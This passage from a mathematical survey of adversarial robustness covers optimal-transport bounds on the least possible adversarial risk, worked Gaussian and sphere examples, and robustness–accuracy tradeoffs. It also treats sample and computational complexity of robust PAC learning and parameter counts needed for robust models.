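The worst case for the classifier is $D_b = 0$, when no classifier can beat a coin toss. Pydi and Jog show that this happens exactly when some pairing puts all partners within $2b$ of each other. For instance, let one class be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the other always equal 0. The least possible risk is then $b$ for budgets up to 1/2, and stays at 1/2 for larger ones. (Pydi and Jog state a risk of 3/8 for this example at $b = 3/4$, but their own theorem gives 1/2, since the adversary can move every input of both classes to the point 1/2.)

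A small change in the distribution can greatly change the least risk. If each of two classes is a single point and the points are exactly $2b$ apart, the least risk is 1/2, but it falls to 0 if they are any farther apart. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) constructs a similar jump with three classes. When the third class is slightly too far from the others to be confused with them, the adversary can confuse only the first two and the least risk is 1/3. When that gap closes, the adversary can confuse all three and the least risk jumps.

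The factor of 2 requires every pair of points to have a midpoint in the space, a condition Dohmatob states explicitly. On the unit sphere with straight-line distance, opposite points are 2 apart, but no point of the sphere is within 1 of both. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid this problem by asking directly whether the adversary can turn the two partners into the same input. Their version therefore also covers attacks that a distance cannot describe, such as erasing pixels.

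*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* extends the formula to classes of unequal size and restates it as a game. The adversary moves each input by at most $b$, shifting the two class distributions to make them as hard to tell apart as possible. In Euclidean space, the lowest possible adversarial risk equals the ordinary Bayes error on the shifted distributions.

### Two Gaussian classes

Let the two classes be normal distributions on a line, with means −3 and 3 and standard deviation 1. If an adversary can move each input by at most $b$, where $b < 3$, its best attack shifts every input by $b$ towards the other class. The shifted classes have means $-(3-b)$ and $3-b$, and the best classifier for them puts its boundary at zero. Its error on them is $\Phi(b-3)$, which Pydi and Jog prove is the least possible adversarial risk.

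| Budget $b$ | Least possible error | Error with the boundary at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 84% |

With a budget of 3 or more, the adversary can give both classes the same distribution, so no classifier does better than one that ignores its input. Above 3, the boundary at zero does worse than chance because the adversary can push most inputs across it. Dohmatob cites two Gaussians with equal variance as a case where the ordinary Bayes classifier is not the most robust one, which is true only when the budget exceeds half the distance between the means.

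The same formula holds in $n$ dimensions with Euclidean distance if each class has standard deviation 1 in every direction, with half the distance between the means replacing 3. High dimension can then make robustness easier. Suppose each of 10,000 coordinates has mean −0.1 in one class and 0.1 in the other. A single coordinate barely separates the classes, but half the distance between the means is $0.1\sqrt{10{,}000} = 10$. Even if perturbations can have length up to 5, about 5% of a typical input's length, the lowest possible error is $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$.

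The adversary gains more when its metric doesn't match the spread of the data. Bhagoji and colleagues solve the case in which the adversary may change every coordinate by up to $b$. Its best attack moves each coordinate's class means towards zero by $b$, stopping at zero, which removes the difference between the classes in any coordinate whose means are within $b$ of zero.

For example, let the class means be ±2 in one coordinate and ±0.1 in 500 others, again with standard deviation 1. Without an adversary, the best classifier weights all 501 coordinates by their means. An adversary with a budget of 0.1 per coordinate can shift both class means to 0 in the 500 weak coordinates, so the most robust classifier uses only the first.

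| Classifier | Error without attack | Error at a budget of 0.1 per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all 501 coordinates | 0.13% | 10.3% |
| Uses only the first coordinate | 2.3% | 2.9% |

Here robustness does reduce accuracy. The weak coordinates together carry useful information, but a classifier that relies on them gives the adversary 500 more coordinates to perturb.

### Localised classes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what properties a distribution with any number of classes must have for a robust classifier to exist. They wanted to reconcile the impossibility theorems with human vision, which copes well with small changes to photographs. Their inputs lie in the unit ball in $n$ dimensions, far enough from its surface that no attack can move them outside the ball. The adversary's perturbations are limited in Euclidean distance, and an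 attack's success is again judged by the corrupted-instance definition.

Suppose some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most $\delta$ at budget $b$. Pal and colleagues prove that at least one class must then be localised, meaning that it puts a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on a set $S$ with

$$\text{vol}(S) \le C e^{-nb},$$

where $C$ is the volume of the region that receives the class's label. If there are $K$ equally common classes, all of them are localised, with $K\delta$ in place of $\delta$ and the volume of the largest labelled region as $C$.

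The proof shrinks a region instead of expanding one. The overall risk is an average over classes, so at least one class has risk at most $\delta$. Let $A$ be the region the classifier assigns to that class, and let $S$ be the set of points whose surrounding ball of radius $b$ lies entirely in $A$. An input from this class withstands every attack exactly when it lies in $S$, so it lies in $S$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

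Expanding $S$ by $b$ never leaves $A$. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a lower bound on the volume of such an expansion:

$$\text{vol}(A)^{1/n} \ge \text{vol}(S)^{1/n} + b\,\text{vol}(B)^{1/n},$$

where $B$ is the unit ball. Since $A$ lies inside $B$, replacing $\text{vol}(B)$ with $\text{vol}(A)$ keeps the inequality true. Rearranging then gives

$$\text{vol}(S) \le (1-b)^n\,\text{vol}(A) \le e^{-nb}\,\text{vol}(A).$$

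With $b = 0.1$ and 1,000 dimensions, $S$ fills less than $2 \times 10^{-46}$ of $A$.

This condition restricts the data very little in high dimension. No attack can leave the unit ball, so all inputs lie in a ball of radius $1-b$, which has only $(1-b)^n$ times the volume of the unit ball. Every class in this setting is therefore localised if $C$ is the volume of the unit ball, whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem adds information only when the classifier gives the class's label to a small part of the ball.

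Pal and colleagues acknowledge that a large $C$ weakens the conclusion. If 95% of inputs are dogs and 5% are cats, a classifier that always predicts "dog" has a risk of 5% at every budget, and its region is the entire ball. They also infer from human robustness that natural images are localised. Measurements in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* support this, although the trained networks tested there remained vulnerable.

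Localisation alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because all classes may be concentrated on the same small set, and then even an accurate classifier may not exist. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class $k$ must have a set $S_k$ that holds at least $1-\delta$ of its probability, and at most $\gamma$ of its probability may lie within $2b$ of the other classes' sets. They prove that under this condition some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most $\delta + \gamma$.

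The classifier outputs $k$ on every point that is in the $b$-expansion of $S_k$ but not in any other set's $b$-expansion. If an input of class $k$ lies in $S_k$ and is more than $2b$ from all the other sets, then moving it by at most $b$ leaves it within $b$ of $S_k$ and more than $b$ from the others, so the classifier still outputs $k$. An input of class $k$ fails to meet these conditions with probability at most $\delta + \gamma$.

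This proof relies on the separation between the sets, not on their volume. For two equally likely classes, the transport formula gives a better bound. Taking $A = S_1$ in Strassen's theorem shows that $D_b$ is at least $1 - \delta - \gamma$, so the least possible risk is at most $(\delta + \gamma)/2$.

A robust classifier can exist even when the classes cross. In another example from Pal and colleagues, inputs lie in the cube $[-1,1]^n$. One class is uniform on a very thin slab around the plane where the first coordinate is zero, and the other is uniform on a similar slab around the plane where the second coordinate is zero. An input of the first class comes within $2b$ of the other slab only if its second coordinate is close to zero, which has probability about $2b$. With a budget of $b = 0.01$, some classifier has a risk of at most about 2% in any dimension. However, a typical input's length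 grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so a fixed budget is a smaller relative change in higher dimensions.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) adopts both conditions, calling them "localized" and "strongly localized". *Concave Certificates* (2026) gives a single condition that is both necessary and sufficient, but only for a given classifier to be robust on a given finite sample.

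### A robust classifier on the sphere

To show that the impossibility theorems leave room for robust classifiers, Pal and colleagues constructed a distribution on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions, with distance along the surface. They fix a point $P$. The first class lies within distance 0.1 of $P$, with a density at distance $\theta$ proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sin^{n-2}\theta}.$$

The points at distance $\theta$ from $P$ form a smaller sphere whose size is proportional to $\sin^{n-2}\theta$. The density of the first class is proportional to $1/\sin^{n-2}\theta$, so the two factors cancel, and the distance from $P$ to a random input of this class is uniform between 0 and 0.1. The second class is uniform on the part of the full sphere more than 0.1 from $P$, and the two classes are equally likely.

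The classifier's boundary is exactly where the classes meet, at distance 0.1 from $P$, so it makes no errors without an attack. At a budget $b$ below 0.1, the adversary can push a fraction $b/0.1$ of the first class across the boundary. In high dimension, almost none of the second class lies near the boundary, because most of the sphere's surface is near the equator. The risk is therefore about $5b$, or 5% at a budget of 0.01, and hardly depends on the dimension.

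This classifier's risk reaches 50% at a budget of 0.1, but a different boundary gives a much lower risk. For a budget of $b$, the construction from the transport formula puts the boundary at distance $0.1 + b$ from $P$. Attacks on the first class then always fail, and attacks on the second class succeed only on points within $0.1 + 2b$ of $P$. In 100 dimensions, with a budget of 0.5 (almost a third of the distance from $P$ to the equator), the risk is below one in a million.

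The sphere theorem of the previous section does not rule this out. The first class's density is unbounded near $P$, so the density factor $V$ in the theorem is infinite and the bound is vacuous. It would still be vacuous if the class were spread evenly over its cap, since $V$ would exceed $10^{100}$ in 100 dimensions. The second class has a density close to uniform, but the theorem covers a class only if the classifier assigns its label to at most half of the sphere, and here the classifier assigns that label to nearly all of it.

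The theorem for concentrated spaces does not apply here either. The sphere is a standard example of concentration of measure, but the theorem requires the distribution of inputs to be concentrated. This distribution is not, because half of the inputs lie in a tiny cap, and expanding the cap by 0.5 adds almost none of the other half. The example therefore contradicts neither theorem, since both assume that the inputs are spread out.

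### How far the most robust classifier is from the most accurate one

A robust classifier is less useful if it has to give up much accuracy. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compare two binary classifiers, the Bayes classifier, which minimizes ordinary risk, and the one that minimizes corrupted-instance risk at budget $b$ among all measurable classifiers. Let $A_0$ and $A_b$, respectively, be the regions where they output 1.

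Morris and colleagues measure accuracy by the distance between these regions, not by the error rate. Inside a fixed bounded part $K$ of the space, they take the larger of two numbers:

$$\max\Big\{\sup_{x \in A_b \cap K} d(x, A_0),\ \sup_{x \in A_0 \cap K} d(x, A_b)\Big\}.$$

This is a local version of the Hausdorff distance. It is small only if each region stays close to the other everywhere in $K$, so a thin spike in one region can make it large even if the spike contains almost no data.

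The theorem requires three things of the distribution. First, each class has a continuous density, and at least one of the two densities is positive at every point. Second, the densities change at a bounded rate near the Bayes boundary. Third, the difference between the densities, weighted by class size, grows at least in proportion to the distance from that boundary. This last condition ensures that the best label is clear just off the boundary and that the Bayes classifier is unique.

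If the Bayes boundary is locally Lipschitz, which allows corners but not cusps, the distance between the two classifiers is at most of order $\sqrt{b}$. If the boundary's direction also changes at a bounded rate, which rules out corners, the distance is at most of order $b$. These rates are for a Euclidean adversary, and Morris and colleagues prove the same rates for other norms under a smoothness condition adapted to the norm.

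The proof explains the two rates. Suppose the robust region $A_b$ extends a distance $D$ beyond the Bayes region. Cutting a ball of radius $r$ out of the protruding part corrects labels where the density difference is at least of order $D$, but it also creates a new boundary that the adversary can exploit, which adds error of relative order $nb/r$. If the Bayes boundary may have corners, the ball has to be about as small as $D$, so cutting improves the classifier whenever $D^2$ is well above $nb$. If the boundary is smooth, the ball can have a fixed size, and cutting improves the classifier whenever $D$ is well above $nb$. Since $A_b$ is already optimal, no cut can improve it, so $D$ is at most of order $\sqrt{nb}$ in the first case and $nb$ in the second.

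Corners increase the adversarial risk because they lengthen the boundary, and an adversary with a small budget $b$ adds roughly $b$ times the boundary's length to the risk, weighted by the density of inputs there. Rounding off a corner at scale $r$ shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to $r$, which reduces this added risk by order $br$. It also mislabels a small region, which increases the ordinary risk by order $r^3$. The reduction and the increase balance when $r$ is of order $\sqrt{b}$. Morris and colleagues offer this calculation as heuristic evidence that the rate for corners is the best possible.

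Two Gaussians with the same mean but different standard deviations show the faster rate. Suppose both means are 0 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. The Bayes classifier chooses the wider class for inputs more than 1.36 from zero. In Pydi and Jog's solution of this case, the most robust classifier's boundary is 0.017 farther out at a budget of 0.01 and 0.17 farther out at a budget of 0.1. The larger shift raises the ordinary error from 33.9% to 34.1%. The increase is small because the two classifiers disagree only near the Bayes boundary, where both labels are almost equally likely. If the boundary moves by order $b$, the ordinary error rises only by order $b^2$.

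A classifier close to the Bayes classifier can still have a high adversarial risk. In the same example, a perturbation budget of 0.5 raises the lowest possible adversarial risk to 45.5%. The theorem also does not cover the separated balls at the start of this section, because it requires nonzero probability everywhere, including in the gap between the classes.

The hidden constants also matter. Morris and colleagues' constant for smooth boundaries grows in proportion to the dimension if other properties of the densities stay fixed. Their result still greatly improves on Morris and Murray's earlier rate of $b^{1/(n+2)}$. In 100 dimensions with $b = 0.01$, the earlier rate is 0.96, while $\sqrt{b}$ is 0.1. But a budget that looks small can be too large for the rates to be informative. In the example with 501 coordinates, a budget of 0.1 was enough to make the most robust classifier discard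 500 of them.

The results above assume that the distribution is known. Morris and colleagues prove the same rates, with high probability, for the most robust classifier on a finite sample, if both densities stay above a positive constant on a bounded region. Even for the slower rate, the proof requires a sample of order $b^{-3n/2}$, up to a logarithmic factor. With ten dimensions and a budget of 0.1, that is about $10^{15}$ examples.

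## What a learner needs to avoid the bound

The error-region bounds apply only if the classifier still makes mistakes after training, and they are weaker if those mistakes are rare enough. Eliminating mistakes or making them that rare may take more examples, more computing time or a larger model than ordinary learning does.

The usual framework for counting examples is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives $m$ random examples, labelled by an unknown concept from a known class, and must output a hypothesis with risk at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Learning is efficient if $m$ grows only polynomially in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. Gourdeau and colleagues keep this framework but replace the risk with the error-region adversarial risk.

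### Learning without assumptions about the distribution

Ordinary PAC learning makes no assumption about the distribution of inputs. FIND-S, for example, learns monotone conjunctions under any distribution. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that the robust version is impossible on bit strings for every class except trivial ones, even if the adversary may flip only one bit. (A trivial class has at most two concepts, which differ on every input, so one example identifies the right one.)

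Their simplest case has two concepts, one that outputs the first bit of the string and one that outputs the second. Suppose the first two bits are always equal in the data. Both concepts then give every example the same label, so a learner can't distinguish them, however much data it has. A learner that picks either one has zero risk. But flipping one of the first two bits of any input makes the concepts disagree, so if the learner picked the wrong one, its adversarial risk is 1. Any other hypothesis must also disagree with at least one of the two concepts on each altered string, so its adversarial risk is at least 1/2 for at least one of them.

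All the errors in this example lie on strings of probability zero, but the result does not require this. For any non-trivial class, Gourdeau and colleagues find two concepts that agree on some string $z$ but disagree when one bit of $z$ is flipped. They choose a distribution in which every string is possible, but each bit that affects either concept has the same value as in $z$ with overwhelming probability. A polynomial number of examples will probably not distinguish the concepts, and almost every input is one bit flip away from a string on which they disagree.

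### The logarithmic threshold for conjunctions

Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, under the uniform distribution, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn monotone conjunctions against an adversary that can flip at most order $\log n$ bits. It is not enough if the number of bits the adversary can flip grows faster than $\log n$.

A concept with $l$ variables outputs 1 on a fraction $2^{-l}$ of all strings, and an adversary typically needs about $l/2$ flips to turn a random string into one of them. An adversary with budget $r$ can therefore exploit concepts of up to about $2r$ variables. For the largest of these, a learner needs about $2^{2r}$ examples to see a positive example, which is polynomial in $n$ only if $r$ is at most of order $\log n$.

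To prove that larger budgets are too much, take two conjunctions of $2r$ variables each, with no variable in common. The probability that both give the label 0 to all $m$ examples is

$$\left(1 - 2^{-2r}\right)^{2m}.$$

If this is at least one half, the learner often has no information about which concept is the true one. With a budget of $r$, however, the adversary can move more than three quarters of all strings to a point where the two concepts disagree. Any hypothesis is wrong there for at least one of them. It follows that for one of the two concepts, the learner's expected adversarial risk is at least 0.19 in each of these cases:

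| Budget $r$ | Variables in each conjunction | Number of examples that is too few |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 350 |
| 10 | 20 | 360,000 |
| 20 | 40 | $3.8 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 50 | 100 | $4.3 \times 10^{29}$ |

The strings must have at least $4r$ bits, but their length doesn't otherwise matter. For comparison, the standard bound for ordinary learning of monotone conjunctions on 1,000 bits is 69,615 examples for 1% error and 95% confidence.

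For small budgets, the learner is FIND-S with a larger sample. It recovers a short concept exactly, so the adversarial risk is zero. For a long concept, its hypothesis errs only on strings that the concept labels 1, and the adversary can rarely reach such a string with so few flips.

The polynomial is large. On strings of 1,000 bits with a budget of 10 flips, about $\log_2 n$, a concept needs at least 35 variables for fewer than 1% of strings to be within 10 flips of a positive one. The proof's upper bound for recovering any shorter concept with 95% confidence is $2^{35}\ln(20{,}000)$ examples, or about $3.4 \times 10^{11}$. The general bound is far larger because it covers all log-Lipschitz distributions, in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor $\alpha$ and bits may depend slightly on each other.

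The negative result depends on the error-region definition. When the concept is a long conjunction, the hypothesis that always outputs 0 has a tiny corrupted-instance risk and needs no data. Learning where the true label changes is the part that takes a lot of data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that, under the corrupted-instance definition, every class with finite VC dimension (a standard measure of complexity) is robustly learnable if the hypothesis may lie outside the class.

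### Decision lists

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) makes the lower bound explicit. If the budget $r$ grows with $n$, then for any constant $\kappa < 2$ and large enough $n$, a learner of monotone conjunctions needs at least $2^{\kappa r}$ examples. The same holds for any class that contains monotone conjunctions.

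They also extended the positive result to decision lists, which are sequences of if-then rules where the first rule whose condition holds determines the output. In a $k$-decision list, each condition is a conjunction of at most $k$ bits or negated bits. For any fixed $k$, a polynomial number of examples is enough against an adversary that can flip $\log n$ bits, under any log-Lipschitz distribution.

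The proof shows that if the error region of such a list is polynomially small, its expansion by $\log n$ flips is also small. This does not hold for every error region. For example, a single flip expands the perfect Hamming code described earlier to the whole cube, but decision lists cannot produce such an error region. Two lists disagree only where some rule $i$ applies in one, some rule $j$ applies in the other, and the rules give different outputs. For each pair of rules, the strings that meet these conditions are those that satisfy an "and" of clauses, each an "or" of at most $k$ bits or negated bits.

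If the formula has many clauses that share no variables, a random string violates many of them. Each takes a separate flip to repair, so an adversary with only $\log n$ flips usually can't repair them all. If the formula has few such clauses, fixing the values of their variables splits it into a manageable number of cases, each with clauses of at most $k-1$ terms, and the same argument applies to each case. A robust learner can therefore run an ordinary learning algorithm with a stricter accuracy target.

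The number of examples required is again far from practical. It grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, with an exponent of order $8^k(1+\alpha)^{2k^2}$. For uniform bits and $k = 2$, that expression equals 16,384. Gourdeau and colleagues leave open whether every efficient PAC learner is automatically robust against $\log n$ flips under the uniform distribution. Results for every class studied up to then suggested that it is.

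### Letting the learner ask questions

A learner that could ask for the label of any string could identify a monotone conjunction with $n$ queries, as an adversary can. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that may ask only about the neighbourhood of their training examples.

Local membership queries let a learner request the labels of strings near an example. For conjunctions that may include negated bits, a robust learner with these queries still faces exponential lower bounds of $2^r$ examples and $2^{r-1}$ queries under the uniform distribution, whatever the query radius. The proof considers pairs of possible concepts with $2r$ variables each. There are $2^{4r}$ pairs, and each answer of 0 rules out at most $2^{2r+1}$ of them. If every answer is 0, at least a quarter of the pairs remain possible after $2^r$ examples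 and $2^{r-1}$ queries.

Local equivalence queries are more powerful. In each query, the learner proposes a hypothesis and asks whether it agrees with the concept everywhere within a given radius of an example. If it doesn't, the learner receives a string on which the two disagree. The usefulness of these queries depends on whether the radius matches the adversary's budget.

If the query radius is smaller than $r$, learning without distributional assumptions remains impossible. Suppose the only input is the string of all 0s. One concept requires the first $r$ bits to be 1, and the other requires the first $r+1$. The concepts agree on every string at a distance less than $r$ from the input, so no query can distinguish them, but the adversary can set the first $r$ bits to 1 and produce a string on which they disagree.

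If the radius equals $r$, conjunctions become easy to learn under any distribution. The learner starts with all $2n$ possible conditions, which are the $n$ bits and their negations. Every counterexample is a string that the concept labels 1 and the hypothesis labels 0, so the learner removes at least one condition each time. Removing a condition never breaks agreement around an example the learner has already checked. For 100 bits, 1% adversarial risk and 95% confidence, 11,286 examples and at most 11,486 queries are enough at any budget.

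These queries rest on a strong assumption, that someone can find a mistake within the adversary's reach whenever there is one and knows the true label there. Gourdeau and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and add the successful attacks to its data. A real attack program, however, may miss some mistakes. For half-spaces with real-valued inputs, even a perfect source of counterexamples may not be enough, because the counterexamples can keep getting closer to the boundary forever. Gourdeau and colleagues avoid this by limiting the adversary's precision.

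### Sample sizes in concentrated spaces

The conjunction results rely on counting bits. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) instead derives a lower bound directly from concentration of measure, so the bound also covers spheres and Gaussian inputs. The bound requires the class to contain pairs of concepts that disagree on roughly any chosen share of inputs, down to exponentially small shares. Half-spaces satisfy this condition, and so do monotone conjunctions on uniform bits.

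With $m$ examples, choose two concepts that disagree on a share of inputs a little below $1/(100m)$. With probability at least 99%, no training example falls where they disagree, so the learner cannot tell which is correct. For at least one of them, its hypothesis then has a risk of order $1/m$ with probability above 49%. In a normal Lévy family, a budget of order $\sqrt{n \ln m}$ is enough to expand such an error region to nearly the whole space, if distances are scaled so that a typical input has length about $n$. A learner that withstands budget $b$ therefore needs at least

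$$m \ge 2^{\Omega(b^2/n)}$$

examples, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. If the budget is a fixed percentage of the input's length, the number of examples is exponential in the dimension. For half-spaces under a Gaussian distribution, Diochnos and colleagues show that this applies to at least half of all concepts, so it isn't caused by a few unusual ones.

For conjunctions, the counting argument is much stronger. On strings of 10,000 bits, the concentration argument with the explicit budgets for the cube shows that a learner needs more than $10^{66}$ examples to withstand 1,000 bit flips, but it gives no useful bound for 100 flips. The counting argument, which uses a pair of disjoint conjunctions, shows that even $10^{59}$ examples are not enough for 100 flips.

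An adversary who can also tamper with the training data can make robust learning impossible at any sample size. Diochnos and colleagues let the adversary delete the examples on which two chosen concepts disagree, a small share $\lambda$ of the data. More data doesn't help, because the adversary deletes those examples from it too. The learned hypothesis therefore has a risk of at least about $\lambda/2$ for one of the concepts. If $\lambda$ is one in a million and each input has 10,000 bits, flipping 270 bits per input then raises the error to at least one half.

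### When data is sufficient but time is not

Some robust learning problems need few examples but a lot of computation. Gourdeau and colleagues construct such problems from any problem that is already hard to learn, using a technique they credit to Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn. They copy each bit of the original input $2k+1$ times and append the correct label as one extra bit.

An ordinary learner only has to read the last bit. An adversary with $k$ flips can change that bit, so a robust learner must ignore it. The robust learner can still recover the original input by taking a majority vote over the copies, since $k$ flips cannot change the majority among $2k+1$ copies. A robust classifier exists, but finding one is as hard as solving the original problem. The result holds for both the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions, and shows that no general method can make robust learning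 as fast as ordinary learning.

### A robust learner for Gaussian inputs

For Gaussian inputs, robustness can require much less. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) considers classifiers whose decision boundary passes close to few inputs. A classifier has boundary profile $K \ge 1$ if, for every $r > 0$, a random input lies within Euclidean distance $r$ of the boundary with probability at most $Kr$. This probability, called the boundary mass, is the adversarial risk under the prediction-change definition. Half-spaces and balls have profiles bounded by a constant, an intersection of $m$ half-spaces has a profile of order $\sqrt{\log m}$, and a convex set has one of order $n^{1/4}$.

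Let $\text{opt}_K$ be the lowest error of any classifier with profile $K$. The labels may be noisy or follow no such classifier at all. Given random examples and a budget $r \le 1/K$, the algorithm finds a hypothesis with error at most $\text{opt}_K + \varepsilon$ and boundary mass $O(Kr)$. Its running time is

$$n^{\tilde{O}(K^2/\varepsilon^2 + K^4r^2/\varepsilon^4)},$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides logarithmic factors. If $Kr$ is at most of order $\varepsilon$, the exponent falls to about $K^2/\varepsilon^2$. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches a known lower bound for learning the same class without any robustness requirement, which applies to algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages. In that range, robustness adds almost nothing to the cost. The total is still impractical, because with $K = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the exponent is about 100 before the hidden factors.

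Earlier algorithms fitted a low-degree polynomial to the labels and output 1 wherever the polynomial exceeded a threshold. Such a classifier can be accurate and still have a boundary close to a large share of inputs. A natural remedy is to require that the polynomial $P$ vary little, on average, over the ball of radius $r$ around an input. If the threshold is chosen at random between 0 and 1, an adversary can change the output only when the threshold falls between the lowest and highest values of $P$ in the ball. But computing those two values is NP-hard in general.

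Lange and colleagues avoid the computation by adding one coordinate, $a$, and fitting a polynomial $Q(x,a)$. The classifier uses only $Q(x,0)$. The values $Q(x,r)$ and $Q(x,-r)$ serve as upper and lower limits for everything in the ball around $x$. To make these limits valid, the algorithm requires

$$\|\nabla_x Q(x,a)\| \le \partial_a Q(x,a),$$

so that raising $a$ increases $Q$ at least as fast as moving $x$ in any direction can change it. Now take any $y$ within $r$ of $x$, and move in a straight line from $(x,r)$ to $(y,0)$. The fall in $a$ outweighs any gain from moving $x$, so $Q$ cannot rise along the way. The same argument from $(x,-r)$ shows that $Q$ cannot fall, and therefore

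$$Q(x,-r) \le Q(y,0) \le Q(x,r).$$

For a half-space whose boundary is at $x_1 = 0$, a suitable function is $\Phi((x_1+a)/s)$ with small $s$. Its slopes in $x_1$ and $a$ are equal, so the two limits are exact.

The labels show which side of the boundary an input lies on, but not how far it is from the boundary. The algorithm does not require that distance, because any $Q$ that satisfies the condition gives valid limits. It minimises the average gap between $Q(x,0)$ and the label, while keeping the average of $Q(x,r) - Q(x,-r)$ at order $Kr$. This is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently relative to the number of coefficients.

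To prove that a good $Q$ exists, Lange and colleagues start from the best classifier with profile $K$ and let $a$ expand or shrink the region where it outputs 1. They blur the result with Gaussian noise at a scale of about $\varepsilon/K$, which adds an error of order $\varepsilon$ because few inputs lie that close to the boundary. A polynomial of degree about $K^2/\varepsilon^2 + K^4r^2/\varepsilon^4$ can approximate the blurred function, and the number of coefficients at that degree accounts for the running time. The polynomial may violate the slope condition slightly, so the algorithm tolerates an exponentially small average violation and then smooths $Q$, after which the limits almost hold around nearly every input. To keep the error within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, the final classifier divides the space into a few parts and uses a different threshold in each. Lange and colleagues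 report that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed both the extra coordinate and the method of dividing the space.

The algorithm's guarantee is consistent with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. For a classifier that gives each label to half of the inputs, the inequality requires a boundary mass of at least $2\Phi(r) - 1$, or about $0.8r$ for small $r$. The algorithm guarantees only an upper bound of $O(Kr)$ with $K \ge 1$, which is never below this minimum. The guarantee becomes trivial at a perturbation budget of $r = 1/K$, which is at most 1.

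The bound for the error region also allows a low risk. Suppose the concept itself has profile $K$. If the hypothesis labels $x$ correctly and neither the hypothesis nor the concept changes its output within $r$ of $x$, the hypothesis is correct on every input in that range. The error-region risk is thus at most $\varepsilon + O(Kr)$. The increase in error that the Gaussian inequality guarantees is never more than $0.4r$, and it becomes severe only at budgets of 2 or 3, which the algorithm does not cover.

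The Gaussian assumption is essential. Lange and colleagues point out that without any assumption on the distribution, learning this class can require exponentially many examples. For example, suppose the inputs come from an exponentially large set of points that are all far apart and have arbitrary labels. A robust classifier exists, but the label of one point gives no information about the label of another.

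### How many parameters a robust model needs

Model size matters for robustness when a classifier fits its training data more closely than the label noise should allow. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved a "law of robustness" for real-valued models. It applies if a smoothly parameterised model with $p$ parameters fits $m$ noisy examples below the noise level, where the inputs are $n$-dimensional and have length about 1. The model's Lipschitz constant must then be at least of order $\sqrt{mn/p}$, up to logarithmic factors, so a small change to the input can change the output a great deal unless $p$ is close to $mn$. Fitting the $m$ examples without requiring robustness takes only about $m$ parameters.

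The Lipschitz constant is no use for a classifier, whose output jumps at the boundary. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace it with $S(h)$, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which is robustness under the prediction-change definition. They assume a distribution that concentrates in the same way as a uniform distribution on the sphere, and a finite class of about $e^p$ classifiers with $p \ge m$. Suppose every classifier in the class has a true risk of at least $R^*$, and $h$ has a training error at least $\varepsilon$ below $R^*$. For large enough samples, they prove that with high probability

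$$S(h) \le \frac{C}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{p}{mn}},$$

where $C$ depends on the distribution, apart from a term of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ that matters only when $p$ is close to $m$. Keeping the boundary at a fixed average distance therefore takes of order $mn$ parameters.

A simple classifier shows where $mn$ comes from. It outputs 1 everywhere except in a tiny ball around each training example labelled 0. It fits all the data, and most inputs are far from every ball, but it must store up to $m$ centres with $n$ coordinates each. This classifier is robust because it gives almost every input the same label. Under a single concentrated distribution, this is the only way to get a large $S(h)$, since any classifier that uses both labels on a fair share of inputs has an average distance of at most order $1/\sqrt{n}$, however many parameters it has. The law is more informative about useful classifiers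 when the data form several separate clusters, and von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to such mixtures.

Neural networks require a stricter measure of robustness because their parameters vary continuously. A tiny change in the parameters can flip every label if the network's scores are all close to zero, even when the boundary is far from most inputs. The stricter measure is the average size of the score divided by the Lipschitz constant of the score function, which is a lower bound on $S(h)$. The requirement is again of order $mn$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

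They trained fully connected networks of increasing width to at least 99% accuracy on the training data, then estimated $S(h)$ by attacking them. The average distance increased with width, then plateaued. This agrees with the direction of the law but doesn't test its threshold, because $mn$ is about 150 million for CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images with 3,072 values each), and the largest fully connected network they trained had about 36 million parameters. The theorem also gives only a necessary condition, so it doesn't show that training a large enough network will make it robust. It sets no requirement for a classifier that doesn't fit the noise in its training labels.

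## Whether the perturbations can be found efficiently

The isoperimetric theorems prove that a misclassified input lies near almost every input, but they don't provide a way to find it. If a hypothesis misclassifies 1% of 10,000-bit strings, at least half of all strings are within 117 bit flips of a misclassified one. More than $10^{275}$ strings differ from a given string in exactly 117 places, so an adversary can't try them all. Random flips can also fail, like the random noise discussed earlier.

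An adversary who knows which inputs the classifier gets wrong may easily find a perturbation that leads to one. For example, if the classifier errs on strings with few 1s, the adversary can change 1s to 0s. It is harder to find a single efficient procedure that works for every hypothesis and concept, where "efficient" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

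### What the adversary can use

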